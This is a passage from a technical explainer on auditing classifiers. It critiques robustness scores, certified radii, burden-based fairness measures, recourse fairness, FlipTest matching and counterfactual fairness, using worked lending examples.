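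- First model: (9 × 4 + 0.1) ÷ 10 = 3.61
- Second model: (10 × 3) ÷ 10 = 3

The first model has the higher CERScore, but a change of 0.1 can reverse one of its decisions, while no change smaller than 3 can reverse any of the second model's. The second model is therefore the better choice if the concern is changes of up to 0.5, but the first is better if the concern is changes of 3.5, which could reverse all ten of the second model's decisions and only one of the first's. Because the choice depends on the size of change that matters, a more useful report would give the share of cases within several distances of the boundary. Certifai could calculate these shares from the distances it already has.

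*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) partly addresses this problem. It replaces the genetic search with an extended version of NICE, computes the average distance for each class separately, and reports both the lowest class average and the mean of the class averages. Separate averages would reveal a model whose approvals are stable but whose refusals are fragile. If all ten inputs belonged to the same class, though, the average would still hide the one at 0.1.

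A high average can also come from a model that hardly distinguishes between people. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 8 to 1, it would approve all four applicants from the start of this section. Their distances from the boundary would be 5, 3, 9 and 11, and the CERScore would rise from 3 to 7. If the lender approved everyone regardless of income and years, there would be no boundary and no counterfactuals, so the score would be undefined. Such a model would be useless for deciding on loans, even though one could call it perfectly robust. This is a good reason always to read the score alongside the model's accuracy.

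Even then, the two numbers don't combine well. The CERScore counts right and wrong decisions alike, so a wrong decision far from the boundary raises the score. Researchers who study worst-case changes usually avoid this problem by reporting the share of cases where the decision is correct and stays the same under any change within a chosen distance.

### Three things called robustness

People use "robust" for at least three properties of a model, and a model can have one without the others.

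Security researchers study the **smallest harmful change**, meaning the least an attacker has to alter an input to get a wrong decision. The CERScore comes closest to this property, as an average of overestimates. But it also counts changes that may not be harmful, because Sharma and colleagues treat every counterfactual as an adversarial example, an input altered to fool the model. That is reasonable for photographs, where a picture of a dog with a few changed pixels is still a picture of a dog. It is much less reasonable for loans. An applicant with $20,000 more income may well deserve a different decision, and a model that never responded to such a change would be worse for the lender. To measure fragility in tabular data, an auditor would have to limit the search to changes that should not affect the decision, such as a slightly different way of recording the same job.

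**Stability under ordinary noise and data errors.** Nobody chooses ordinary noise or data errors to do the most damage. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified robustness, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that the changes an attacker would choose rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Suppose a model has 100 numerical inputs and a flat boundary at a straight-line distance of 3 from some case. Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every input moves the case by about 10, but reverses the decision only about once in 740 tries, because almost all of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

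Real data errors are often large. If a clerk types an extra zero and an applicant's income of $40,000 becomes $400,000, the lender approves the loan whether the applicant was 1 or 10 units from the boundary. The direct test of robustness is to put realistic errors into the data and count how many decisions change.

Distance to the decision boundary doesn't measure whether a model stays accurate when the population changes. In a recession, applicants with the same incomes and job histories may default more often. The model's decisions and the distances would stay the same, but more of the approvals would be mistakes. Only a score that uses outcomes can detect this. De and colleagues score changes in the incoming data separately from robustness.

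### Certified radii

A search that fails to find a reversal within some distance doesn't prove that none exists. A certified radius comes with such a proof: every input within that distance of x gets the same decision as x. It is a lower limit, so the true distance lies between the two:

certified radius ≤ true distance ≤ distance found by a search

For a linear rule, simple geometry shows that the refused applicant at (4, 2) is about 1.41 from the lender's boundary in a straight line, and that no smaller change can get them approved. For more complicated models, Brau and colleagues describe three main approaches. Formal verification uses a solver, which is exact but very slow for large networks. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a built-in limit on their steepest slope, so CLEVER's division gives a proven lower bound on the distance when it uses that limit instead of an estimate. Randomised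 smoothing adds noise to the inputs and works with any model.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that most work on smoothing uses. For the refused applicant, with their usual settings, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Here it is 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of $10,000 on the income and one year on the job history.
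2. Run the model on 100 noisy copies of the applicant to find the most common decision, which is "refused".
3. Run it on 100,000 more noisy copies and count the refusals. Suppose there are 92,140.
4. Work out how low the true share of refusals could plausibly be. With 99.9% confidence, it is at least 0.9188.
5. Compute the radius as σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9188), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The result is about 1.40.

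This is just under the true value of 1.41. With only 1,000 noisy copies and the same share of refusals, step 4 would need a larger allowance for sampling error, and the radius would drop to about 1.2.

The certificate covers a smoothed version of the lender's model, which decides by majority vote over the noisy copies, rather than the model itself. Cohen and colleagues show that the two are identical for linear rules like the lender's, but in general they differ. Suppose the lender's model had a defect that made it approve anyone with an income between $40,100 and $40,200. Few noisy copies would land in so narrow a strip, so the certified radius would fall only to about 1.37. Yet the deployed model would reverse its decision after a raise of $100, a distance of 0.01. To benefit from the certificate, the lender would have to make its decisions with the smoothed version, running the model many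 times per applicant.

A certificate also does not indicate whether the decision is right. Brau and colleagues write that a model that is confidently wrong about a case remains so throughout the certified radius.

### Certified methods in 2025 and 2026

Most of the progress has been on images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and certifying each image took 110 seconds. A Lipschitz-bounded network can certify an image in a single run of the model. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind. That radius is small, allowing a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in 1,000 pixels. Transformers, the design behind language models, remain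 difficult to certify because their attention layers have no limit on their slope, and Brau and colleagues know of none certified at comparable radii.

For ordinary networks, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes a proven limit on the slope around a given input, whereas CLEVER estimates that limit from samples. In one experiment, its certified radii were on average 6.14 times as large as those from a cruder bound.

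The proofs' guarantees hold only if the software applies them correctly. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier whose code had exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that distance. They also warn about a common shortcut for computing the slope limit, which approaches the right value from below. If the program stops too early, it underestimates the slope and overestimates the radius. Goodfellow made the same complaint about CLEVER.

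Tabular models have received much less of this attention, and the methods suit them less well. Bell-curve noise makes no sense for an input such as the purpose of a loan, and a single radius sets the same limit for every input after scaling, whether it is measured in dollars or years. Work on formal verification uses definitions that suit such data better. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) adopts one with a separate tolerance for each input and a minimum level of confidence. An auditor could then ask whether any confident decision changes when income moves by less than $500 and job history by less than a month. This robustness is global, meaning that it covers all possible applicants and not just those in an evaluation dataset.

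Many comparisons of tabular models still rely on attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests neural networks and kernel machines, a family that includes SVMs, with an attack that keeps the altered records feasible. The kernel machines were more robust on phishing-website and bank-marketing data, and the neural network was more robust on the Adult census data. This makes it doubtful that the 2020 experiment, in which the neural network was the most robust in every comparison, reflects a general rule.

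The number of inputs is another obstacle. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) demonstrates AURORA, a tool for assessing robustness, on a tree-based model that detects network intrusions. To keep the computation feasible, the researchers first cut the data to four inputs. By comparison, the German Credit data in Certifai's sample scan have 20 inputs.

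## Distance from approval as a fairness score

Two lenders might each refuse 40% of women and 30% of men. At one, the refused women need about $2,000 more income to get approved, and at the other they need $30,000 more. A comparison of refusal rates can't tell these lenders apart, but a comparison of distances can. Certifai's fairness score therefore reuses the distances from the counterfactual search and averages them separately for each group. Sharma and colleagues call this average the burden:

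burden of a group = average of d(x, c*) over the group

Taken literally, the formula would count applicants whom the model approves by a wide margin as adding to their group's burden, because the nearest counterfactual explanation of an approved applicant is a refusal. CognitiveScale avoids this in the product documentation by setting the burden to zero for approved people and to the distance from approval for refused people.

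CognitiveScale then compares the groups' average burdens with the Gini index, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. For two groups with burdens a and b:

Gini index = |a − b| ÷ (2 × (a + b))

The index is 0 when the burdens are equal and 0.5 when one group has all of the burden. In the documentation, a fairness score of 100 corresponds to equal burdens and a score of 0 to a burden that falls entirely on one group. The exact formula is unpublished. The simplest one that fits both endpoints for two groups is:

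score = 100 × (1 − Gini index ÷ 0.5)

The scores below use this scaling as an illustration, and Certifai's own values may differ.

### Refused applicants or all applicants

Sharma and colleagues measured burden on the Adult data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They searched for counterfactual explanations for everyone in the training data with the unfavourable prediction and averaged the distances by race. The burden was higher for Black people and people in the category "Other" than for the remaining groups, which they took as a sign that the model could be unfair. They show the result as a bar chart and give no values in the text, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

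The 2019 preprint also reports a puzzlingly high accuracy, with its network predicting income correctly for 99.20% of the test data. Sharma and Paydarfar (2020), in *FaiR-N*, got about 82% from an ordinary network on the same dataset. A difference this large often means that information about the answer has leaked into the inputs, though the preprint doesn't give enough detail to check. The accuracy matters because the preprint's Adult experiments kept only people whose income the model predicted correctly. That excludes hardly anyone at 99% accuracy, but at 82% it would exclude a sizeable group, including all the high earners whom the model wrongly placed in the lower class, who arguably have the strongest complaint.

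The experiment averages distance over refused people only, while the method in the product documentation averages over everyone and counts approved people as zero. This choice can determine the result. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples has two groups of ten applicants. It refuses two people in group A and six in group B, and every refused person is at distance 2 from approval.

- Over refused applicants, the burden is 2 for both groups. The Gini index is 0 and the score is 100.
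- Over all applicants, the burden is (2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4 for group A and (6 × 2) ÷ 10 = 1.2 for group B. The Gini index is 0.8 ÷ 3.2 = 0.25 and the score is 50.

Under the first method, a lender that refuses group B three times as often gets a perfect score.

The Gini index also ignores the absolute size of the burdens. If the lender halved its refusals in both groups, to one and three, the ratio between the burdens would not change and the score would stay at 50. The score also doesn't show which group is worse off, and it depends on how many groups the user specifies. If four groups had a burden of 0.4 and a fifth had 1.2, the burdens would still differ by a factor of three, but the illustrative score would be 71, because the maximum of the index rises to 0.8 for five groups.

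Sharma and Paydarfar instead calculate an index by raising e to the power of minus the difference between the burdens. The lender's index is 0.45, on a scale where 1 is fair. This index does change with the size of the burdens, but it also changes with the units. If the lender recorded income in units of $100,000 and job history in decades, both burdens would shrink to a tenth and the index would rise to 0.92.

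### Burden, approval rates and errors

When approved people count as zero, burden is the product of two simpler numbers:

burden = share of the group refused × average distance of the refused

For group B this is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If every refusal counted as 1 regardless of distance, burden would be the refusal rate. Equal burdens would then mean demographic parity, the condition that a model approves the same share of each group. This is why Sharma and colleagues describe burden as a more nuanced version of demographic parity. The description fits the product documentation but not their own experiment, which averages over refused people only and so leaves out the refusal rate.

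Even the documented version doesn't guarantee demographic parity, since a short distance can offset a high refusal rate. A lender that refuses 60% of one group at an average distance of 1, and 20% of another at an average distance of 3, imposes a burden of 0.6 on both. The score is 100, although the lender refuses the first group three times as often. An auditor could avoid this by publishing both the refusal rate and the average distance for each group.

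Burden is even less closely related to error rates. Sharma and Paydarfar show with two examples that equal burdens and equal error rates do not imply each other. A model that makes no errors has the same error rate for every group, but the women it refuses may still be further from approval than the men it refuses. Refused men and women may also be equally far from approval on average while the model makes more mistakes about women.

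In practice, differences in burden and in error rates can shrink together. Sharma and Paydarfar trained a network on the Adult data to reduce the difference in burden between men and women while keeping people far from the boundary. The difference in true positive rates, meaning the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies, fell from 0.40 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.8%. They also tried four existing methods for reducing differences in error rates. Using Certifai's genetic search, they measured a difference in burden between the sexes of 0.68 for an ordinary network and between 0.16 and 0.23 for these methods. Part of that improvement may be arithmetic, because if approved people count as zero, any method that brings refusal rates closer together will tend to bring burdens closer too.

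### People the model should have approved

The lender might defend group B's higher burden by arguing that more of that group's applicants would have defaulted. To assess this defence, an auditor has to distinguish justified refusals from mistaken ones.

In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) study recourse, the changes a person could make to turn a refusal into an approval. They object to the common practice of comparing groups by the average cost of recourse among refused people, because it ignores how many people in each group the model refuses. They therefore multiply the average cost by the refusal rate, which gives the same formula as the documented version of burden. On artificial data, a classifier designed to equalise distances looked fair by average cost alone, but including refusal rates revealed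 a clear difference between groups.

Their next step is to count only qualified people, such as applicants who would repay. They call the result social burden, a term from earlier work by Milli and colleagues:

social burden = share of qualified people refused × their average distance from approval

Suppose everyone the lender approved would repay, neither of the two people refused in group A would, and three of the six refused in group B would. Group A's social burden is 0. Group B has seven people who would repay, and the lender refused three of them, so its social burden is 3/7 × 2, or about 0.86. If none of the six would repay, the social burden would be 0 for both groups, and by this measure the lender's defence would succeed.

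| Version of burden | Average over | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 experiment by Sharma and colleagues | Refused people | 2 | 2 |
| CognitiveScale documentation | Everyone, with approved people as zero | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Social burden in Barrainkua and colleagues | Qualified people, with approved people as zero | 0 | 0.86 |

A similar measure already existed. Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*, combined error rates and distances into a "normalized accuracy weighted burden". Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, give the formula:

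accuracy-weighted burden = total distance of wrongly refused people ÷ (number of inputs × number of qualified people)

For group B, with two inputs, this is 6 ÷ (2 × 7), or about 0.43. It equals the social burden divided by the number of inputs, so it gives the same ratio between groups as the social burden does. Kuratomi and colleagues report that the combined measure was more consistent than the error rate or the distance alone.

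Both measures require the auditor to know which refused people were qualified. A lender rarely finds out, because it never gave them the loan. Researchers can use German Credit for this only because everyone in that dataset received a loan.

Barrainkua and colleagues also warn against judging fairness by the difference between groups, since a lender can close it by treating the better-off group worse. They prefer to measure the burden of the worst-off group, and propose a training method that gives more weight to qualified people who are far from approval. In one test on the Adult data, with people grouped by race, the method cut the worst-off group's social burden from 4.56 to 3.01. The largest difference between groups rose from 0.03 to 0.85 because the other group improved more. For two groups with these burdens, the illustrative Gini score would drop from almost 100 to 84 even though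 both were better off.

They also report that a standard correction for unequal true positive rates made recourse worse. With people grouped by sex, it raised the worst group's social burden from 4.73 to 24.46 in one set of runs. But after the correction, the true positive rate was 0.00 for both sexes, as if the model approved no one, while its reported accuracy was 80%. A model that approved no one would be right only about 76% of the time on these data. The result may therefore reflect a faulty correction more than a general conflict between fair decisions and fair recourse.

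### Whether equal decisions bring equal recourse

Cavus and Yardimci (2026) tested the question more widely in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, using German Credit, Adult and three other credit datasets. On each dataset they trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models, the last of which add up many small decision trees. They then searched for counterfactual explanations for up to 50 refused people from each group, using What-If, NICE and the multi-objective search from the earlier comparison of methods. What-If returns the nearest real person whom the model approves. None of the methods could change the protected attribute. The searches produced 3,357 counterfactuals, all of which reversed the decision.

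For each group, Cavus and Yardimci averaged the distance, the number of inputs changed, and the margin by which the altered person cleared the decision threshold. They defined disparity as the disadvantaged group's average minus the other group's, or zero if that was negative. Friedman tests, which rank the alternatives within each dataset and check whether the rankings agree more than chance would explain, gave these p-values:

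| Comparison | Distance | Inputs changed | Margin past threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three model classes | 0.058 | 0.836 | 0.289 |
| Three search methods | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.004 |
| Three bias corrections and no correction | 0.002 | 0.706 | 0.580 |

The tests don't establish Cavus and Yardimci's conclusion that the class of model does not drive disparity in recourse. A p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and with only five datasets the test could easily miss a real difference.

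With three methods and five datasets, the Friedman statistic cannot exceed 10, but the reported value for the margin is 11.09, so the test must have counted several results from the same dataset separately. Such results tend to be similar, so the p-values for the significant results probably overstate the evidence.

The search method matters for audits because changing it altered the disparities even though the models stayed the same. What-If produced the largest disparities, while multi-objective search brought the disparity in distance and in the number of inputs close to zero. Cavus and Yardimci call multi-objective search the most equitable method. That makes sense for a lender choosing how to advise applicants, but an auditor wants the true distances, and the method with the smallest disparity isn't necessarily the most accurate. What-If can only return real people, so it exaggerates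 the distance for a group whose members resemble few approved applicants, even if the boundary is close. A search that finds shorter distances for everyone also tends to shrink the difference between groups.

Their definition of disparity replaces negative differences with zero. If the difference were 0.02 in one dataset and −0.02 in another, the average disparity would be 0.01 instead of 0. A more erratic search can therefore look less fair without favouring either group. Small samples have the same effect, and German Credit had only 14 refused people in the disadvantaged group.

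A developer could improve a burden score without changing the model. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, designed a search that gives two groups counterfactuals at similar distances, often by increasing both distances. For a logistic regression model that predicts crime rates, the median distances were 1.75 and 1.20 with an ordinary search and 2.06 and 1.91 with theirs. The difference fell from 0.55 to 0.15, although neither group was any closer to a favourable decision. The method is meant for advising people, but it would also improve a model's score in an audit.

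### What happened when the predictions became fairer

Cavus and Yardimci also retrained the models with three bias corrections. Reweighting gives some training cases more influence, uniform resampling balances the groups, and preferential resampling duplicates or removes cases near the decision boundary. They judged predictions acceptable if the ratio between the groups' approval rates, or between their true positive rates, lay between 0.80 and 1.25.

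The corrections often improved predictions without improving recourse. In a dataset on home equity loans, for example, reweighting moved the ratio of true positive rates for logistic regression from 1.331 to exactly 1. Yet across all datasets, the average disparity in distance rose from 0.0076 without correction to 0.0121 with reweighting and 0.0125 with uniform resampling. These disparities are small, given that the largest possible distance is 1.

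Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling, which reduced the average disparity in the margin from 0.200 to 0.093. However, the differences between corrections were not statistically significant for either the margin or the number of inputs changed. In the Adult data, preferential resampling brought approval rates close to parity, but it made the model 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to identify high earners among women as among men. That ratio is well outside the range Cavus and Yardimci consider acceptable.

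They suspect that reweighting pushes the boundary into regions with little data on disadvantaged applicants, though they did not measure this. A simpler possible explanation is that the average includes only refused people. Suppose five of the six refused people in group B are at distance 1 and the sixth is at distance 7, so the average is still 2, the same as in group A. If the lender lowers its cut-off from 8 to 7, the five people at distance 1 are approved and the sixth is now at distance 6. Both refused people in group A are now at distance 1.

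After the correction, the average distance from approval among refused people has fallen from 2 to 1 in group A and risen from 2 to 6 in group B. The two groups were equal before and now differ by 5, although everyone originally refused is now either approved or closer to approval. Averaged over all applicants, the burden has halved in both groups, to 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. Research on whether fair predictions lead to fair recourse should therefore report both averages, or follow the same people before and after the correction.

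The example also shows that two groups with equal averages can differ widely in how many members a given change would help. Before the lender lowered its cut-off, a raise of $10,000 would have got five of the six refused people in group B approved, but neither of the two in group A. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, build on measures that capture this difference. Equal effectiveness requires that the same share of each group can obtain approval through the available changes, and equal choice of recourse requires that each group has the same number of changes that work for enough of its members. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2025), in *FACEGroup*, point out that a group's average can also hide differences between its subgroups. They split each group according to which approved people its members could realistically come to resemble through small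 steps, and compare how many members obtain approval through changes of different sizes.

### Distance and effort

All of these measures assume that equal distances take equal effort to close. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and 2 years in the job and another with an income of $10,000 and 5 years both have a total of 6, so both are at distance 2. To get approved through income alone, the first needs a 50% raise, and the second has to triple their income.

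The same change can also be harder for one person than for another because of their circumstances. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that tells all rejected students to retake a standardised test. This is much easier for a student who can afford tutoring and several attempts than for one who can't, but a burden score would treat the two students alike. If such differences run along group lines, recourse could be very unequal between groups even with a score of 100.

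Researchers generally acknowledge the problem. Artelt and Hammer call distance a proxy for difficulty and note that choosing a good one may require domain knowledge. Sharma and Paydarfar say that equal distances should represent equally difficult changes, but this leaves the problem of choosing a scale that makes them so. Barrainkua and colleagues let the difficulty of a change depend on a person's group in their formulas, then use straight-line distance for everyone in their experiments. Certifai's default scale reflects how much people differ from each other, not how hard it is for any of them to change.

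### Causal recourse

One response is to measure the actions people would have to take instead of the distance between two rows of data. In a 2024 survey, Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe doing this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each fact about a person depends on others. The method infers what the data don't record about the person, applies an action, and recalculates everything the action affects. It then looks for the action that leads to approval with the least effort.

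Suppose that each year in a job raises a man's income by $5,000 and a woman's by $2,500. A man and a woman both earn $40,000 after 2 years, so the lender refuses both, and both are at distance 2. If they stay in their jobs, the man's total rises by 1.5 a year and the woman's by 1.25, so he will qualify after 1.33 years and she will qualify after 1.6. Both need less than the two extra years that the lender's rule alone suggests, because their incomes rise too. The causal calculation also shows that the woman must wait longer than the man, a difference that burden doesn't capture because both are at distance 2.

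Fragkathoulas and colleagues also describe a fairness test by von Kügelgen and colleagues that is based on this idea. Recourse is fair to an individual if it would have taken the same effort had that person belonged to a different group. In the example, the woman's starting salary must have been $35,000. As a man with the same starting salary, she would now earn $45,000 and would need only one more year. She needs 1.6 years, so her recourse is unfair by this test, even though the lender's rule ignores sex. The test does not determine whether the lender is responsible for a difference that arises from her employer's pay.

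The main objection is that someone has to supply the causal model, because querying the lender's system cannot show how a year in a job affects income. A wrong or missing equation can make the advice wrong. Some methods in the survey estimate the effects of actions from historical data instead of assuming exact equations, but they still need a causal model of which facts affect which others.

A causal model also does not show how difficult each action is for a particular person. It may correctly predict that one more year in the job will get two applicants approved, but that year may be routine for one and very difficult for the other, who has to care for a sick relative. To compare their effort, an auditor would need evidence about the applicants' lives as well as the audited model's decisions.

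## Changing a person's group and running the model again

An auditor can also test a model for discrimination by changing one person's group and checking whether the decision changes. The three common ways to do this differ in what happens to the rest of the person's data.

Take a woman with an income of $30,000 and 4 years in her job. Her total is 3 + 4 = 7, so the lender, which requires 8, refuses her. Suppose again that each year in a job raises a woman's pay by $2,500 and a man's by $5,000. The auditor could:

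- change "female" to "male" in her record and leave everything else alone;
- find the man in the file who most resembles her and compare the two decisions;
- estimate what she would be earning as a man and run the model on that income.

The first method finds no difference and the third finds one. The result of the second depends on who else is in the file.

### Altering only the protected attribute

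The lender's rule gives a total of 7 whichever sex the record shows, so the lender refuses the applicant both times. Any model that never receives the protected attribute will also give the same result both times. Since the auditor knows that such a model will pass before running the test, passing is no evidence of fair treatment.

Many organisations leave the attribute out on purpose. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call this policy "fairness through unawareness" and object that other inputs, known as proxies, can carry the same information. According to Fragkathoulas and colleagues, postcodes can stand in for race, personality tests for disability, and résumé keywords for gender. A lender that refused everyone from a mostly Black district would pass the test if its model had no input for race.

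When a model does receive the attribute, the test can show that the model uses it directly. But the altered record may describe a rare kind of person. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that changing a person's race while keeping their postcode can produce a combination that is rare in a segregated society. The training data may include few such people, so the model's decision on this record may be weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

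### Comparing a person with their nearest match

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids invented combinations by matching members of one group with members of the other. It uses optimal transport, which pairs every woman with a man so that the distances within pairs are as small as possible overall. Exact pairing is slow on large datasets and changes drastically from one sample to the next, so *FlipTest* approximates it with a neural network.

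Toolkits use a simpler version. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, compare each member of the disadvantaged group with the nearest members of the other group. De and colleagues do the same in ComplAI with a single nearest neighbour, and compute:

FT = |F+ − F−| ÷ n

When comparing women with men, n is the number of women. F+ is the number of women the model refuses while approving their match, and F− is the number it approves while refusing their match. Clarify omits the absolute value, so a positive result means that more of the flips go against women. Black and colleagues swap the two symbols, which could easily mislead someone comparing reports.

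Suppose a model refuses 15 of 100 women while approving their matched men, and approves another 15 while refusing their matched men. The counterfactual fliptest (FT) score is |15 − 15| ÷ 100 = 0. ComplAI converts this into a fairness score of 100, although 30 of the 100 pairs received different decisions. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* notes that values near zero occur when the two kinds of flip balance out. An auditor can reveal these flips by publishing both counts, as Black and colleagues do.

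Their hiring example shows that the subtraction can hide differences in how individuals are treated. The data are artificial, with work experience and hair length as the only inputs, and the model comes from a training method designed to equalise hiring rates. It hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women, which looks fair. But among 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose matches it hired, and hired 1,215 whose matches it rejected. The 715 rejected women tended to have short hair. The model had evened out the hiring rates by using long hair as a proxy for being a woman, which put short-haired women at a disadvantage. Clarify's formula would reduce the two counts to (715 − 1,215) ÷ 10,000 = −0.05, a slight advantage for women.

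Errors in the matching probably caused some of those flips. When Black and colleagues matched two groups with identical distributions, about 3% of people still flipped in each direction. In the hiring example, 7% flipped in one direction and 12% in the other, so matching error is unlikely to explain most of the flips.

### What the matching adds

If each woman has exactly one match and each man serves only once, the subtraction also removes everything the matching contributed. The women the model approves are those in pairs where it approves both people, plus F−. The men it approves are those in the same pairs, plus F+. Therefore:

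F+ − F− = men approved − women approved

The signed score is then the difference in approval rates, which the auditor could have computed without matching anyone. Black and colleagues prove that, with exact matching, the two counts are equal if and only if the model approves the same share of both groups. In the hiring example, the net flips came to 5 points and the gap in hiring rates was 3 points. These figures differ because the matching was approximate.

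Nearest-neighbour matching breaks this identity, since one man can be the closest match for many women. If 20 refused women are closest to the same approved man, his approval counts 20 times, and the score then depends heavily on a few people. The score also can't be calculated from summary tables. AWS advises customers leaving Clarify to recompute its post-training bias metrics from each group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions, but those counts don't show who resembles whom.

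Closer matches don't necessarily make the test more informative. As a dataset grows, the nearest man to a refused woman will tend to have almost the same income and years as her. If sex is not an input, two people with identical inputs always get the same decision, so flipped decisions tend to disappear as the matches improve. The model then passes the test, but the result is as uninformative as when only the person's sex is changed.

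To detect proxies, the auditor must match people on some inputs and let others vary. Popoola and Sheppard match credit applicants only on features that reflect their ability to repay, such as income and credit score, and leave out postcodes. Matched applicants must also have the same recorded outcome. If the model treats them differently, the postcode may be the reason. The auditor must still decide which features are legitimate grounds for a decision.

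Black and colleagues show how much depends on that choice. In another artificial example, one group has more prior arrests than the other, and a model rates people as high risk mainly if they have two or more. Comparing people with similar numbers of arrests reveals no discrimination within those subgroups. Optimal transport instead matches one whole group to the other, so it pairs people with others who have fewer arrests. The model rates 2,572 of 10,000 people as high risk but their matches as low risk, and it never does the reverse. The first comparison is more appropriate if arrests are a sound measure of risk, and the second is more appropriate if they mostly reflect where the police patrol.

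ComplAI creates a different problem by adding artificial people to the data before it looks for matches. De and colleagues worry that in a small dataset the nearest real match may not be very similar. They therefore use NICE to generate an altered version of each person that gets the opposite decision, and keep the versions whose protected attribute is unchanged. On data about 890 Titanic passengers, this raised the fairness score for sex from 0.29 to 0.59, and they consider the higher score more reliable.

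The increase may come from the method itself. If the model approves 8 people out of 100 in a group, the method adds up to 92 artificial approvals and 8 artificial refusals, which would leave the group with 100 of each. The same happens to a group with 82 approvals. De and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. The share with a favourable prediction appears to go from 8% to 48% for men and from 82% to 50% for women. The ratio they use to compare the sexes rose from 0.16 to 0.97, although the model did not change.

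### Predicting the rest of the person

Kusner and colleagues propose changing the protected attribute and everything it influences. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. In symbols, with A for the protected attribute, a for the person's actual group, a′ for another group, x for their other data and Ŷ for the model's prediction:

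P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | x, a)

This must hold for every possible prediction y. The bar means "given what we know about this person", so both sides concern the same individual. The calculation works like the one for causal recourse, except that the auditor changes the person's group instead of applying an action.

The refused woman earns $30,000 after four annual rises of $2,500, so she started on $20,000. A man with the same starting salary and four rises of $5,000 would earn $40,000, for a total of 4 + 4 = 8. The lender would approve him, so by this definition its refusal of the woman is unfair. As with causal recourse, the result depends on an assumed effect of sex on pay.

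Causal and non-causal tests can even give opposite verdicts. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer prices policies using a preference for red cars. Aggressive drivers tend to like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Put in numbers, let U be a driver's aggression, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let the preference for red cars be X = A + U. A member of the group with X = 3 has an aggression of 2. Two insurers might charge this driver as follows:

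| Pricing rule | Actual price | Only race altered | Race and its effects altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 × X | $300 | $300 | $200 |
| $100 × (X − A) | $200 | $300 | $200 |

The first insurer ignores race, so it passes the test that changes only race, but it charges this driver $100 more than an equally aggressive driver from another group. The second insurer fails that test because it uses race to correct for the misleading signal, but it is counterfactually fair.

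Something similar can happen in medicine. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two versions of a risk algorithm, one with race and one without. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk, partly because their family history records were less complete. Black participants made up 66.1% of the people it placed in the top half for risk, compared with 74.4% for the version that included race. A test that changes only race would pass the version without race, even though it is less accurate, and could fail the version that includes it.

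Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They assumed that the earlier grades and exam scores depend on race, sex and an unobserved quantity they called knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. Under these assumptions, a model that predicted first-year grades from estimated knowledge alone was counterfactually fair. It was modestly less accurate than a model that used all the observed variables, with a typical error of 0.929 compared with 0.873.

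The main difficulty is that different causal models can fit the same data perfectly and still give different results for individuals. Suppose every applicant has 4 years in the job. Half of the women earn $20,000 and half $30,000, while half of the men earn $30,000 and half $50,000. Under one model, the better-paid women would also have been the better-paid men, so a woman earning $30,000 would have earned $50,000 as a man, and the lender would have approved her. Under another, the order is reversed, so she would have earned $30,000 as a man, and the lender would still have refused her. Both models predict the same distribution of incomes within each group. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experimental data on every variable generally can't show which model is correct.

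They still prefer this definition to one based on average effects, because an average could hide strong discrimination against half of a group and strong favouritism towards the other half. FT could also hide these opposing effects.

Black and colleagues repeated the law school test with a model that predicts whether a student will finish in the top half of the class. Kusner and colleagues' causal model produced 811 flips and optimal transport produced 835, all in the same direction. Black and colleagues take this as a sign that an auditor can often do without a causal model. But the two methods flagged somewhat different people, and those flagged by optimal transport had higher grades and exam scores. Nobody knows whether the causal model is right, so the agreement shows only that the two methods give similar totals on this dataset.

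### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

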